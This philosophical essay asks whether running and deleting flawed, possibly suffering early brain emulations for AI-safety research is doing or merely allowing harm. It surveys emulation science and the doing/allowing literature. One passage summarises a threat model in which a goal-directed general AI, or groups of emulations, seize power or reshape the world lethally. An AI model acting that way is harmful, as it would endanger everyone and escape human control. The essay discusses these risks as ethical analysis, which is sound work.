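# Doing and Allowing Harm When Early Brain Emulations Are Sacrificed for AI Safety

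## Early brain emulations and the argument that they could make AI safer

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, or of a typical brain of some species, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built a human brain emulation. Some people who worry about AI have argued for building one before anyone creates other forms of general AI, meaning machines that match or exceed people at nearly every mental task, because they think this order would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

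Researchers would probably create a long series of flawed emulations before producing a working human one. If those early versions are conscious, they might suffer, and none of them will have agreed to it. Researchers who continue would then be doing harm, meaning that their own actions cause it. Those who refuse would hurt no one, but they might be allowing harm, because emulations could perhaps have helped prevent a catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters morally, and they disagree more when the harm done falls on particular minds in a laboratory while the harm allowed is a slightly higher risk for everybody.

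This matters only if an emulation is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Smashing a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, but kicking the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. A newborn baby is a moral patient even though it cannot reason or have duties. On most accounts, a moral patient must be able to have experiences that feel good or bad, though some accounts use other criteria, such as having aims of one's own. Philosophers have not settled whether software could be a moral patient.

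### How a brain would become a program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. They distinguish a simulation, which produces the right outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. The safety argument needs an emulation because it relies on getting a real person's judgement and values, but that closeness to the original also makes suffering a serious possibility.

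Recording neural activity has to come first because it needs a living brain. Microscopes can follow thousands of neurons at once using dyes or proteins that brighten when a cell is active. Electrodes detect individual electrical spikes, but from fewer cells. Experimenters can also use light-sensitive proteins to switch chosen neurons on or off and observe the downstream effects.

Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

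Modellers then have to turn the diagram into something that computes. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes about the simplest way of doing it, which Philip Shiu and colleagues applied to the fruit fly in 2024. Write the connectome as a table of numbers A, where the entry A_ij counts the synapses (the junctions between cells) running from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. The strength of each connection in the model is then

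w_ij = c × A_ij

where c is one constant for the entire brain, which the modellers found by trial and error. Each model neuron adds up its weighted inputs while its charge slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons share the same threshold, the same resting voltage and the same delays. Real neurons differ in all of these, and real synapses differ in how much current they pass, so the count is a stand-in for facts that the map does not contain.

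A living brain also keeps changing the synaptic strengths w_ij. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for a second or less, others for hours, and over days and weeks new ones grow and old ones disappear. Most current models leave out the slower changes. A human emulation built that way might respond plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn anything or form a lasting memory.

### Why the first versions would go wrong

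Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. It does not reveal which receptors are there or how many ion channels a cell has, both of which help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, but its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance from any synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The measured flow often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some signals bypass the wiring.

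The rules by which synapses change are even harder to determine. Imaging at the necessary resolution kills the tissue, so nobody can examine a synapse in an intact brain and then examine it again an hour later in the same detail. Small chemical changes to these processes have large effects in people. For example, common antidepressants alter emotional responses, and benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) interfere with forming memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore begin as a recognisable person and gradually become less like them.

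Brains also depend on constant signals from the body, including hormones, heartbeat, breath, hunger and touch, and a simulated body would supply a crude version of them. The problem arises even in insects. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* covers a map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026, in which local circuits distributed through the animal share the control of behaviour. A brain without those circuits, or with bad imitations of them, lacks part of the system it normally works with.

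Engineers could catch some of these faults without running the emulation, but others would show up only when it ran. Zanichelli and colleagues expect modellers to make progress by running the emulation, comparing its activity and behaviour with the original's, and using the differences to decide what to measure or change next. This is ordinary engineering for a worm, but for a human brain, each repetition might mean starting up a faulty mind.

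Any account of what a faulty emulation would experience, if anything, is conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from people whose brain chemistry or bodily signals have changed, and it may not apply to software. If neural inhibition were too weak, activity might spread as it does in a seizure. If fear could be learned but never unlearned, an emulation might grow steadily more frightened with nothing in its surroundings to explain why. Missing signals from the lungs might feel like numbness, or something closer to suffocation. Many faults would presumably produce no experience at all, since people often lose consciousness when their brains are badly disrupted, and a few might be pleasant. Observers could also miss distress completely, because an emulation needs working speech or movement to show it, and those may have failed.

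### The state of the work in late 2026

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and now have around ten maps from individual worms, but they can still record from only about half of its neurons at once. The better models, such as BAAIWorm, reproduce simple sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl, but they do not learn. Forty years after the first map, the simplest nervous system that anyone has studied thoroughly still lacks a faithful emulation, which is a reason to doubt that a human connectome would quickly yield a human mind.

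Mapping has moved fastest in the fruit fly. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord) in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), whose team at Google helped make it, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

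Claims about running such a brain have gone further than the evidence. In March 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and reached "91% behavior accuracy". The model used the wiring, the synapse counts, labels for which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple leaky neuron described above. Two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) called the fly a work in progress. Neuroscientists wanted to know how the brain could steer the body when the model seemed to have no nerve cord, and *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some of them accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

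Within two weeks, another group had used a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a digital fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* discusses this chimera alongside Eon's claim. If a network based on a worm's wiring can be trained to make a digital fly walk, lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model's internal workings are correct. Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

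The male fly map set off a second wave of videos in September, with virtual flies playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had been overtrained on a single piece of music and made little use of what it saw. Mineault also states flatly that these virtual brains are not conscious. This is a reasonable conclusion about models this crude, though there is no agreed test that could confirm it.

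Mapping a mouse brain is a much larger task. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of its brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging an entire mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion. Better tracing software has since greatly reduced the cost of correction.

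The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that human checkers had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Large computer clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons and no human wiring diagram. Assuming that emulation of some smaller animal succeeds first, Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions, but adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* also puts the goal a few decades away.

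### The safety argument

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* presents joint work with Carl Shulman and sets out the case for achieving brain emulation sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, published the transcript.

The talk starts from the claim that general AI could change the world very quickly. Its owners could copy it as easily as any program, run it faster on better hardware and have many identical copies work together with little friction. It could also improve itself by doing AI research. A capable system with goals rearranges its surroundings to suit them, and Salamon holds that most large enough rearrangements would kill us. The range of possible goals is enormous, and designing a machine whose goals leave room for people takes great precision.

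Emulations look better by comparison because they are more familiar. A copy of a person would start with that person's values. However, Salamon treats a world of emulations as a transitional stage with its own risks. Emulated researchers could also design general AI, probably faster than other people, and groups of copies might seize power or lose their human values as they compete with one another. The argument therefore depends on whether going through a period of emulation improves the odds of developing general AI that is under control.

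Salamon thinks early brain emulations would probably make AI safer, mainly by giving researchers more time to work on safety. Suppose two countries are racing to build general AI, and the leader is four years ahead, as Salamon says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader reaches emulation first and can run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than human speed, they would have the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety. Computers would also seem slower to emulations that sped up along with them, so the emulations would have longer to study each new AI program. And because emulated people resemble people, institutions could prepare rules and safeguards before the technology arrived. Salamon also imagines testing an emulated worker repeatedly from the same starting point until its behaviour in a role is predictable, but grants that moral objections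 might prevent this.

### Doubts about the argument

Timing is the most damaging problem for the argument. Forecasts of general AI vary widely, but many of the people most worried about it expect it within ten or twenty years, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. Even after general AI arrives, emulation might not follow quickly. An AI that could do all the thinking would still have to wait for cultured neurons to mature, for technicians or robots to slice and scan a mouse brain as a check, and for the human scan itself. Those steps could take six months if everything worked the first time, but over a year seems more likely. Salamon mentions using a partly controlled AI to build emulations, but that route assumes some of the control that emulations were supposed to provide. The argument is strongest if governments hold back other AI long enough for emulation to catch up.

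Cost and speed also weaken the argument. A detailed human emulation might need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips of the mid-2020s, which would rent for perhaps $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. Running at a thousand times human speed also looks unattainable on such machines, because the chips must all exchange results at every tiny step of simulated time. A more realistic ceiling is about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give an emulation twenty years of subjective time, which is useful but far less than the four thousand years it would have at a thousand times human speed.

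It is also unclear whether an emulated person would deserve more trust than an AI. People with human values have done terrible things, and no one has ever lived as a program that can be copied and paused, let alone during an arms race. Engineers can train and inspect an AI in ways that would be hard to apply to a scanned brain. A copy with the flaws described earlier, such as slightly wrong learning rules, may no longer have the judgement of the person who was scanned, and attempts to make it cleverer would make it even less like that person. Salamon concedes that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

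Salamon is least sure whether anyone could speed up emulation without also speeding up the AI it is supposed to forestall. Emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, all of which could help engineers build AI loosely modelled on the brain. This is less of a worry than it once was, because recent AI progress has owed little to brain maps and emulation research is tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. An extra $100 million for the field would probably speed up general AI very little, though rough estimates of how much it would reduce risk are also small.

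Together, these doubts suggest that early brain emulations are unlikely to make AI safer. The moral question remains, because a small chance of averting a very large catastrophe might still seem to justify considerable harm.

### The standing case

The following case is invented. No laboratory has done anything like it, and none could today.

Suppose a laboratory scans a human brain and runs 1,000 successive versions of the resulting emulation. Each version is conscious and spends 30 subjective days in distress before the staff delete it and start the next. None has agreed to take part. The last version works, and the laboratory uses it for AI safety research. By then, the earlier versions have endured about 30,000 days of distress in total, or roughly 82 years. (At $40,000 an hour and ordinary human speed, the computing alone would cost nearly $29 billion, so the case assumes a rich sponsor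 or much cheaper machines.) If the laboratory had declined the project, none of those minds would have existed, and the risk of an AI catastrophe would have stayed the same.

Real researchers would not know whether their early versions were conscious or suffering. The case assumes they are both, to keep that uncertainty separate from the question of what may be done to them. It does not specify how much the final emulation lowers the risk.

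Three variants differ in what the laboratory is trying to do. In the debugging variant, the engineers are trying to build a healthy emulation, and distress is an unwanted by-product. They learn what they need from faults that happen to cause distress, and would be glad if every version felt fine.

In the measurement variant, the staff deliberately cause distress. They subject an emulated mind to fear, pain or isolation and record how it behaves, perhaps to find out whether it would stay trustworthy under pressure, so an emulation that felt nothing would be useless to them.

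In the builder variant, the distress is again a by-product of debugging, but the laboratory is also developing the kind of general AI it fears. It says others will build such a system anyway and that it wants a safe emulation ready in time. It could also lower the risk by stopping its own work on general AI.

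## Doing harm and allowing harm

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If the rescuer stops to free him, the two passengers will die. Most people think the rescuer may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is sitting in the road, and the rescuer can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down the slope, where it will crush the trapped man. Most people think the rescuer may not push it, even though in both cases one man dies and two live if the rescuer continues to the hospital.

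In the standing case, the laboratory seems to do harm, like the person who pushes the boulder, while anyone who declines the project seems to allow harm, like the person who drives past. But some steps in an emulation project are omissions, and software could carry out others with nobody watching. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes something a case of doing harm, and these accounts disagree about some of those steps.

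### Accounts of the distinction

The modern debate began with a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. On Foot's account, a harm comes at the end of a sequence of events, and a person can relate to that sequence in four ways. They can initiate it by starting it, sustain it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, or forbear to prevent it by not stopping it when they could have. Initiating and sustaining count as doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent count as allowing it. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, gives the example of a burning building. Setting the building alight initiates the sequence, and adding petrol when the fire is about to go out sustains it. Leaving the extinguisher on the wall would be forbearing to prevent the harm.

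Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm is different from the distinction between acting and failing to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes the example of an actor who does harm without acting, by failing to turn up and so spoiling the performance. Conversely, someone who phones a lawyer to cancel a regular donation has acted, but only allows the child who depended on it to starve.

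The likelihood of a harm is also separate from whether someone does it or allows it. A poisoner whose doses had a 20 per cent chance of failing still kills the victim if they work, while the only person able to water a plant merely allows its death by leaving it alone, even if the death is certain. In the standing case, the distress is certain and the catastrophe is only possible. If the distress were unlikely and the catastrophe almost certain, the laboratory would still be risking doing harm, and people who declined would still be allowing harm.

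Someone merely allows a harm only if the sequence that leads to it is independent of them in some way. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man has allowed this death, although it would be odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. So the distinction cannot depend on whether the threat came first. Nobody has found an easy way to define the relevant kind of independence, because any preventable harm depends somehow on the people who could have prevented it.

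On Quinn's own account, a person does harm when the contribution of theirs that most directly explains the harm is an action, and allows it when that contribution is an inaction. The rescuer who drives past is acting, but the driving explains the trapped man's death only by explaining why nobody freed him. Jonathan Bennett objected that Quinn takes for granted what an action is, since pushing the boulder could equally be a failure to leave it where it was.

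Bennett instead proposed counting the ways in which the person could have moved at the time. The person does the harm if most of those movements would not have led to it, and allows the harm if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else they might have done would have spared it. Someone who fails to move a slug out of a car's path allows harm, because almost anything else they might have done would also have left it there.

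It is easy to construct counterexamples to Bennett's test. Suppose that if Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so the test implies that Henry does harm by sitting still, although he seems only to allow it. In a more damaging example from Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin stands by, ready to shoot if the first one hesitates. Victor would still have died if the first assassin had done most of the other things he could have done, so the test implies that the first assassin merely allowed the death, which is plainly wrong. This matters for the builder variant because a laboratory whose own general AI caused a catastrophe would have done harm even if a rival had been ready to build the same system a month later.

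Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, reviews the book in which Fiona Woollard tries to specify what belongs in one of Foot's sequences. Woollard holds that a person does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts runs from their behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive, meaning that something is so, or if it is an absence that goes against what everyone takes for granted. Someone who pushes a car off a cliff does harm, because the push, the roll and the crash are all positive facts. If the car is already rolling and someone moves a rock that would have stopped it, they are connected to the driver's death only through the absence of a rock. That absence is unremarkable, so they allow the death. But if the rock belonged to the driver, who had put it there for protection, its absence is part of the harmful sequence and moving it is doing harm.

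Blair doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can depend so much on surprise. If someone sucks the oxygen out of a room and kills the person inside, Woollard can count this as doing harm because people expect air to contain oxygen. But in a war zone where bombs that burn up the oxygen are common, nobody is surprised when it is missing, so Woollard's account seems to imply that the bomber merely allows people to suffocate.

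The same difficulty would arise for flawed emulations, because many of their faults consist of something missing. Engineers might be surprised when missing lung signals distressed the first version, but by version 600 they would expect it. It would be absurd to say that they had gone from doing harm to merely allowing it because the fault had become routine. The account works better if what counts as normal depends on the kind of mind involved. A mind copied from a human brain needs to feel that it is breathing, even if the staff have become used to its distress.

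### Classifying the laboratory's steps

Starting a run is easy to classify as doing harm. The engineer initiates the sequence by acting, and could have done almost anything else without causing distress. A chain of positive facts connects the command to the suffering mind. The debugging variant is equally a case of doing harm, because whether someone does harm is a separate question from whether they intend it.

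Leaving a distressed version running is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. If staff must renew the job every hour, each renewal sustains the harm. If the program continues until somebody stops it, staff allow the distress on Bennett's account, because almost anything they could do, such as going home, would leave it running. But the harm is hardly independent of the people who started the program.

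Quinn describes a similar case in which you are on a train, on your way to rescue five people, and see a man on the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it continue because you want to reach the five. Quinn counts this as doing harm, because the train is under your control and you want it to go on. A laboratory that leaves a version running to get the data also wants the run to go on, even if it regrets the distress.

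Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, agrees that people can do harm through objects but questions whether control and intention explain it. Someone who could easily block a rolling log, but lets it hit an enemy out of spite, still only allows the harm. A driver who freezes while the car skids into a pedestrian intends nothing, yet does harm, because we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body. The laboratory's own computer, running an experiment the laboratory designed, seems much more like the car than the log. Leaving the version running therefore most plausibly counts as doing harm, although cases where people fail to undo what they started raise a further puzzle. But Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in experiments that moral disapproval affects whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing, so someone who already dislikes the project may be too quick to call every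 part of it doing.

Cutting an emulation's computing power removes something that was keeping it running. Jeff McMahan developed tests for such cases using the example of a firefighter's safety net. A person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter places a net below. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people instead, the firefighter seems only to let the jumper die. On McMahan's account, removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided it and it either needs more support from the remover or is not yet working. The firefighter meets these conditions because he provided the net and it has not yet caught anyone.

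The motives in this example are distracting because the enemy is malicious and the firefighter is trying to save lives. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* removes this difference in motive with a case in which a man needs a net to save his wife at another building. He still seems permitted to take back his own net, but not to take one that belongs to the jumper.

By McMahan's tests, a laboratory that shuts down its own computers allows the emulation to stop, because the laboratory provided the computing power and that power needs a constant supply of electricity and money. An intruder who cut the supply would be doing harm. The laboratory only allows harm, however, if it does no more than shut the computers down. In the standing case, staff delete each version, destroying the stored data from which they could have resumed it, and this looks more like an attack on the mind than a withdrawal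 of support.

Nor does it cover switching off only part of an emulation. Suppose the staff save money by switching off the simulated lungs while the rest keeps running. The missing signals hurt only because the laboratory is running a mind that needs them. In a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an executioner opens the trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, McMahan's tests might imply that he merely allows the man to hang. Samuel Rickless avoids this result by pointing out that no threat was under way until the trapdoor opened, and the same reasoning would make switching off the lungs a case of doing harm.

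Some philosophers think that removing a barrier to harm is neither doing harm nor allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it morally between the two. They think people should give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, and more still to avoid doing harm. Even if shutting down an emulation only allows harm, it may be wrong. Parents who fail to feed their children allow them to die, and few people would excuse them for that reason.

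Suppose the laboratory automates the debugging with a search program that changes the settings, starts a new version, scores it, deletes it and tries again. No person decides to start any particular version. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* discusses systems that make decisions without continuous human input but cannot bear moral responsibility for them. A search program certainly could not bear that responsibility.

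Woollard thinks our concepts may not yet settle who counts as doing what an autonomous machine does. Nobody has the same relationship to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one, and societies may have to adopt conventions about who acts through it. But Woollard rejects the idea that constraints on doing harm lapse in such cases. If a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital and a pedestrian is trapped in the road, the car should stop, just as a human driver should. The search program is less puzzling than the car because the laboratory set it up in order to start new versions, so running it is doing harm.

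The laboratory could do harm even if nobody could trace how a particular version of an emulation came to suffer. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a sealed box containing millions of unknown mechanisms and a button that will somehow kill a member of the audience. Anyone who presses the button knowing this does harm. MacAskill and Mogensen also argue that an arms dealer who supplies a brutal dictator is actively involved in the killings, even though the dictator chooses to kill and another dealer would have made the sale. By the same reasoning, the laboratory would still be actively involved in the harm if it let one of its emulated researchers run the experiments.

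Declining to build any emulations is forbearing to prevent harm, as long as the danger comes from other people's work. It still counts as allowing harm if declining takes some action, such as writing to a funder to return a grant. In the builder variant, though, the laboratory itself contributes to the danger. If it dropped the emulation project but kept developing general AI, and its own system caused a catastrophe, it could not say that it had merely failed to prevent the catastrophe.

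### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

On Foot's explanation, doing harm violates a negative right, which is a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a positive right, which is a right to help. Negative rights are usually stronger. Liu objects that this doesn't explain why they are stronger. We may think so only because we already think killing is worse than letting die.

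Quinn tried to supply the missing reason. Suppose rights against harm had no special strength. Other people could then injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose. Otherwise they would have to leave you alone, but only because their gain would not exceed your loss, and your refusal would make no difference. You would have no real say over your body, which would in effect belong to the community. For your body to belong to you, your refusal must sometimes prevail even when others need your body more than you do.

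In the standing case, a morality without this protection would weigh 82 years of distress against the expected benefit to everyone alive. If the benefit were larger, the minds' objections would not matter beyond the distress already counted. On Quinn's view, their objections also matter in themselves. High enough stakes can override the protection, and a person can waive it by agreeing to the harm, but none of the emulations has agreed.

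Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn has shown only that some rights must take priority. A morality that protected the upper half of the body more strongly than the lower half would also give people some say over their bodies. Woollard's answer begins with what it means for something to belong to someone. A laptop is not really mine if anyone may take it whenever they want, or if I must use it to type up strangers' work whenever they would benefit more than I would lose. Ownership therefore requires both a constraint on interference by others and a permission to withhold one's own things from them much of the time. A constraint against doing harm protects people from interference, and a permission to allow harm leaves them free to use what is theirs. Neither the constraint nor the permission is absolute, and Woollard thinks, for instance, that people must sometimes make large sacrifices when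 they find themselves in an emergency.

Liu instead argues that killing involves a wrong that letting die does not. In both cases you lose your life and your authority over it, but a killer also interferes with that authority. This interference can be wrong even when it achieves nothing. In Liu's example, a neuroscientist tries to control your mind with a device that doesn't work. You lose nothing, but the neuroscientist has still wronged you. People who judge actions by their results can accept this argument because it treats the interference as an additional bad thing, but they would still have to decide how bad the interference is.

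### A mind on somebody else's hardware

Quinn's and Woollard's arguments usually concern victims with bodies. An emulation's closest equivalent to a body is a rack of chips that the laboratory bought. If the constraint against doing harm protects what belongs to the victim, the laboratory might say it is only using its own property.

I think this reply confuses the mind with the machinery. Staff could move a paused emulation to different chips and it might never notice, so no particular chip is to it what my heart is to me. When the laboratory causes distress, it affects what the emulation feels, fears and remembers, and those things belong to a mind if anything does. Quinn's argument allows for this, since he writes of having a say over one's person as well as one's body. Legal title to the machinery would not settle the matter even for a human, because a patient with a rented artificial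 heart would still have a right that the rental company not use it to cause pain.

Woollard's discussion of driverless cars supports the same point. Following Christian List, Woollard thinks it plausible that a car matters only derivatively, because it has no conscious experience. Any rights it had over its own body would depend on what was good for beings that matter in themselves, so society could require an empty car to put itself in the way of an accident. The emulations in the standing case are conscious by assumption, so this reason for denying a claim over oneself does not apply to them.

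Such a claim would still have limits, because a right to run without interference does not include a right to run forever at someone else's expense. Woollard's argument also protects the laboratory's control over its own equipment. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing partly because the victim loses only the life they would have had with the agent's help. Some killings share this feature, and Kamm thinks they can be as easy to justify as letting die. An emulation that runs on the laboratory's machines depends on the laboratory's help for every moment of its life, so Kamm's reasoning might make ending it easier to justify. The same reasoning does not help justify the 30 days of distress, because inflicting distress is not withdrawing help. The constraint therefore seems to protect these emulations more securely against torment than against being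 switched off, at least if the laboratory owes them no special care for having created them.

The idea of having a "say" also fits badly if the emulation is too damaged to understand its situation or form a view about it. A newborn baby cannot refuse anything either, but few people think this makes hurting one easier to justify. A mind in distress presumably wants the distress to stop, and that may be enough of a refusal for the argument to work. Samuel Scheffler's defence of the distinction avoids the problem because it starts from the agent. Scheffler argues that we must see ourselves as specially responsible for what we do if we are to hold ourselves to moral requirements at all, since those requirements are meant to regulate our own conduct. If Scheffler is right, the distinction applies to the engineers whatever the victim is made of.

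### Bathtubs and trolleys

James Rachels argues against the distinction by comparing two deaths in a bathtub. Smith drowns his young cousin. Jones enters the bathroom planning to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expects us to agree that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

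Scott Hill replied that the cases also differ because Smith never had the option of letting the boy die. Suppose a third man finds the boy drowning and holds him under anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either of the others, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the boy back to life. Both replies rest on judgements that some readers will not share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Richard Trammell suspected that the men's malice is so overwhelming that it hides any smaller difference.

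Quinn's reply better clarifies the standing case. The doctrine concerns how hard a harm is to justify, and two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. The police can justify entering your home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, but when they have no justification, their break-in is at least as bad as the neighbour's. So a laboratory might need a much stronger reason to run its experiments than other people need to decline them. Yet someone who declined out of sheer indifference to a catastrophe could deserve just as much blame.

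Bennett accepted the distinction between doing and allowing harm but denied that it matters morally. On his account, the difference is only in how many of the movements available to the agent would have led to the harm, and it is hard to see why that number should matter. He thought killing usually seems worse than failing to save because it is usually easier to avoid. You can refrain from killing strangers all day without effort, whereas saving them might take everything you have. When the effort is the same, Bennett saw no moral difference between killing and failing to save.

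This is a good objection to Bennett's version of the distinction, but the assassin and the settling dust suggest that his version is not the one we care about. Even if Bennett were right, causing the distress and failing to prevent an AI catastrophe would not be equivalent in the standing case. A laboratory can avoid causing the distress simply by not starting, whereas preventing a catastrophe by means of emulation would be slow, expensive and uncertain. But Bennett also warned people who decline that "I could have prevented it, but I did not" does not mean "I had nothing to do with it". Someone who turns down a real chance to avert a catastrophe has made a choice that needs defending.

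The trolley cases seem to show that doing harm can be permissible even when it saves only a few lives. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer away from five people on one track towards one person on another. She thought the driver may turn, because the driver will kill somebody either way and should kill fewer. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander would allow five deaths by doing nothing and would kill one person by turning the trolley, yet most people still think the bystander may turn it. A supporter of the laboratory might argue that if we may kill one person to save five, we may also make 1,000 minds suffer to protect billions.

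Kamm answers that the distinction still matters at the switch. If there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone, which would make no sense if killing five were no harder to justify than letting five die. Thomson later concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley at all. If a third track led to the bystander, few bystanders would choose it, and Thomson thought they could not then sacrifice a stranger instead. William Fitzpatrick disagreed. He argued that morality cannot demand such an extreme sacrifice from the bystander, but that the reasons for reducing the number of deaths remain.

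Whoever is right about that, the laboratory's situation differs from that of the bystander at the switch. The bystander redirects a threat that is already heading for somebody, whereas the laboratory creates a new harm to minds that the AI danger was not going to reach, in order to obtain a tool that might help with that danger. The debugging variant is closer to another of Foot's cases, in which a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide can reach them only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do it. The measurement variant differs even more from the switch case, because the distress serves the laboratory's plan.

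### The paralysis argument

William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible with our lives.

They begin with an example in which you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay other travellers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so your trip may cause a different person to be born. That person will drive, have children and affect other people's days in turn. Over the centuries, some people will die in accidents that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, and others will avoid accidents that would have killed them. You don't know who these people are, and you have no reason to expect your trip to cause more deaths than it prevents.

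The equal chances do not cancel out if doing harm has extra weight. Suppose that both going out and sitting still carry the same chance, p, of leading to some distant harm of size h, and the same chance of leading to some distant benefit of size b. If you go out, you do the harm, which counts k times as much as a harm you allow, where k is greater than 1. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that benefits get no such bonus. For example, if you can save one person with a vial of medicine or let somebody else use it to save five, you should hand it over. In a simplified form, the comparison is then

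going out: p × (b − k × h)

sitting still: p × (b − h)

Sitting still is better by (k − 1) × p × h. This advantage is small for any one effect, but the effects multiply over the centuries until the total advantage outweighs the value of the groceries. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the situation to rolling a pair of magic dice for a dollar when a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone, and it seems clear that you should not roll.

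They find the conclusion that we should sit still so absurd that they take it as a reason to doubt the ordinary doctrine, at least when people combine that doctrine with the view that morality leaves them mostly free to live as they like. If they are right, the special objection to what the laboratory does might be a mistake.

Charlotte Unruh replies in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour raises somebody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. Driving to the supermarket may lead to a death in 200 years, but it does not make any particular person more likely to die, because it is just as likely to prevent that person's death as to cause it. The deaths that driving might cause therefore count no more than those it might prevent, so they give no reason to stay at home.

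MacAskill and Mogensen considered a similar reply and rejected it, using a case from Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose computer will not brake for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to the deaths of a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances. They think the town still may not use it, which suggests that the constraint applies even when nobody's prospects get worse. I find the ambulance less clearly wrong than they do, and in any case, giving up a firm view about it is much easier than accepting that nobody may go shopping.

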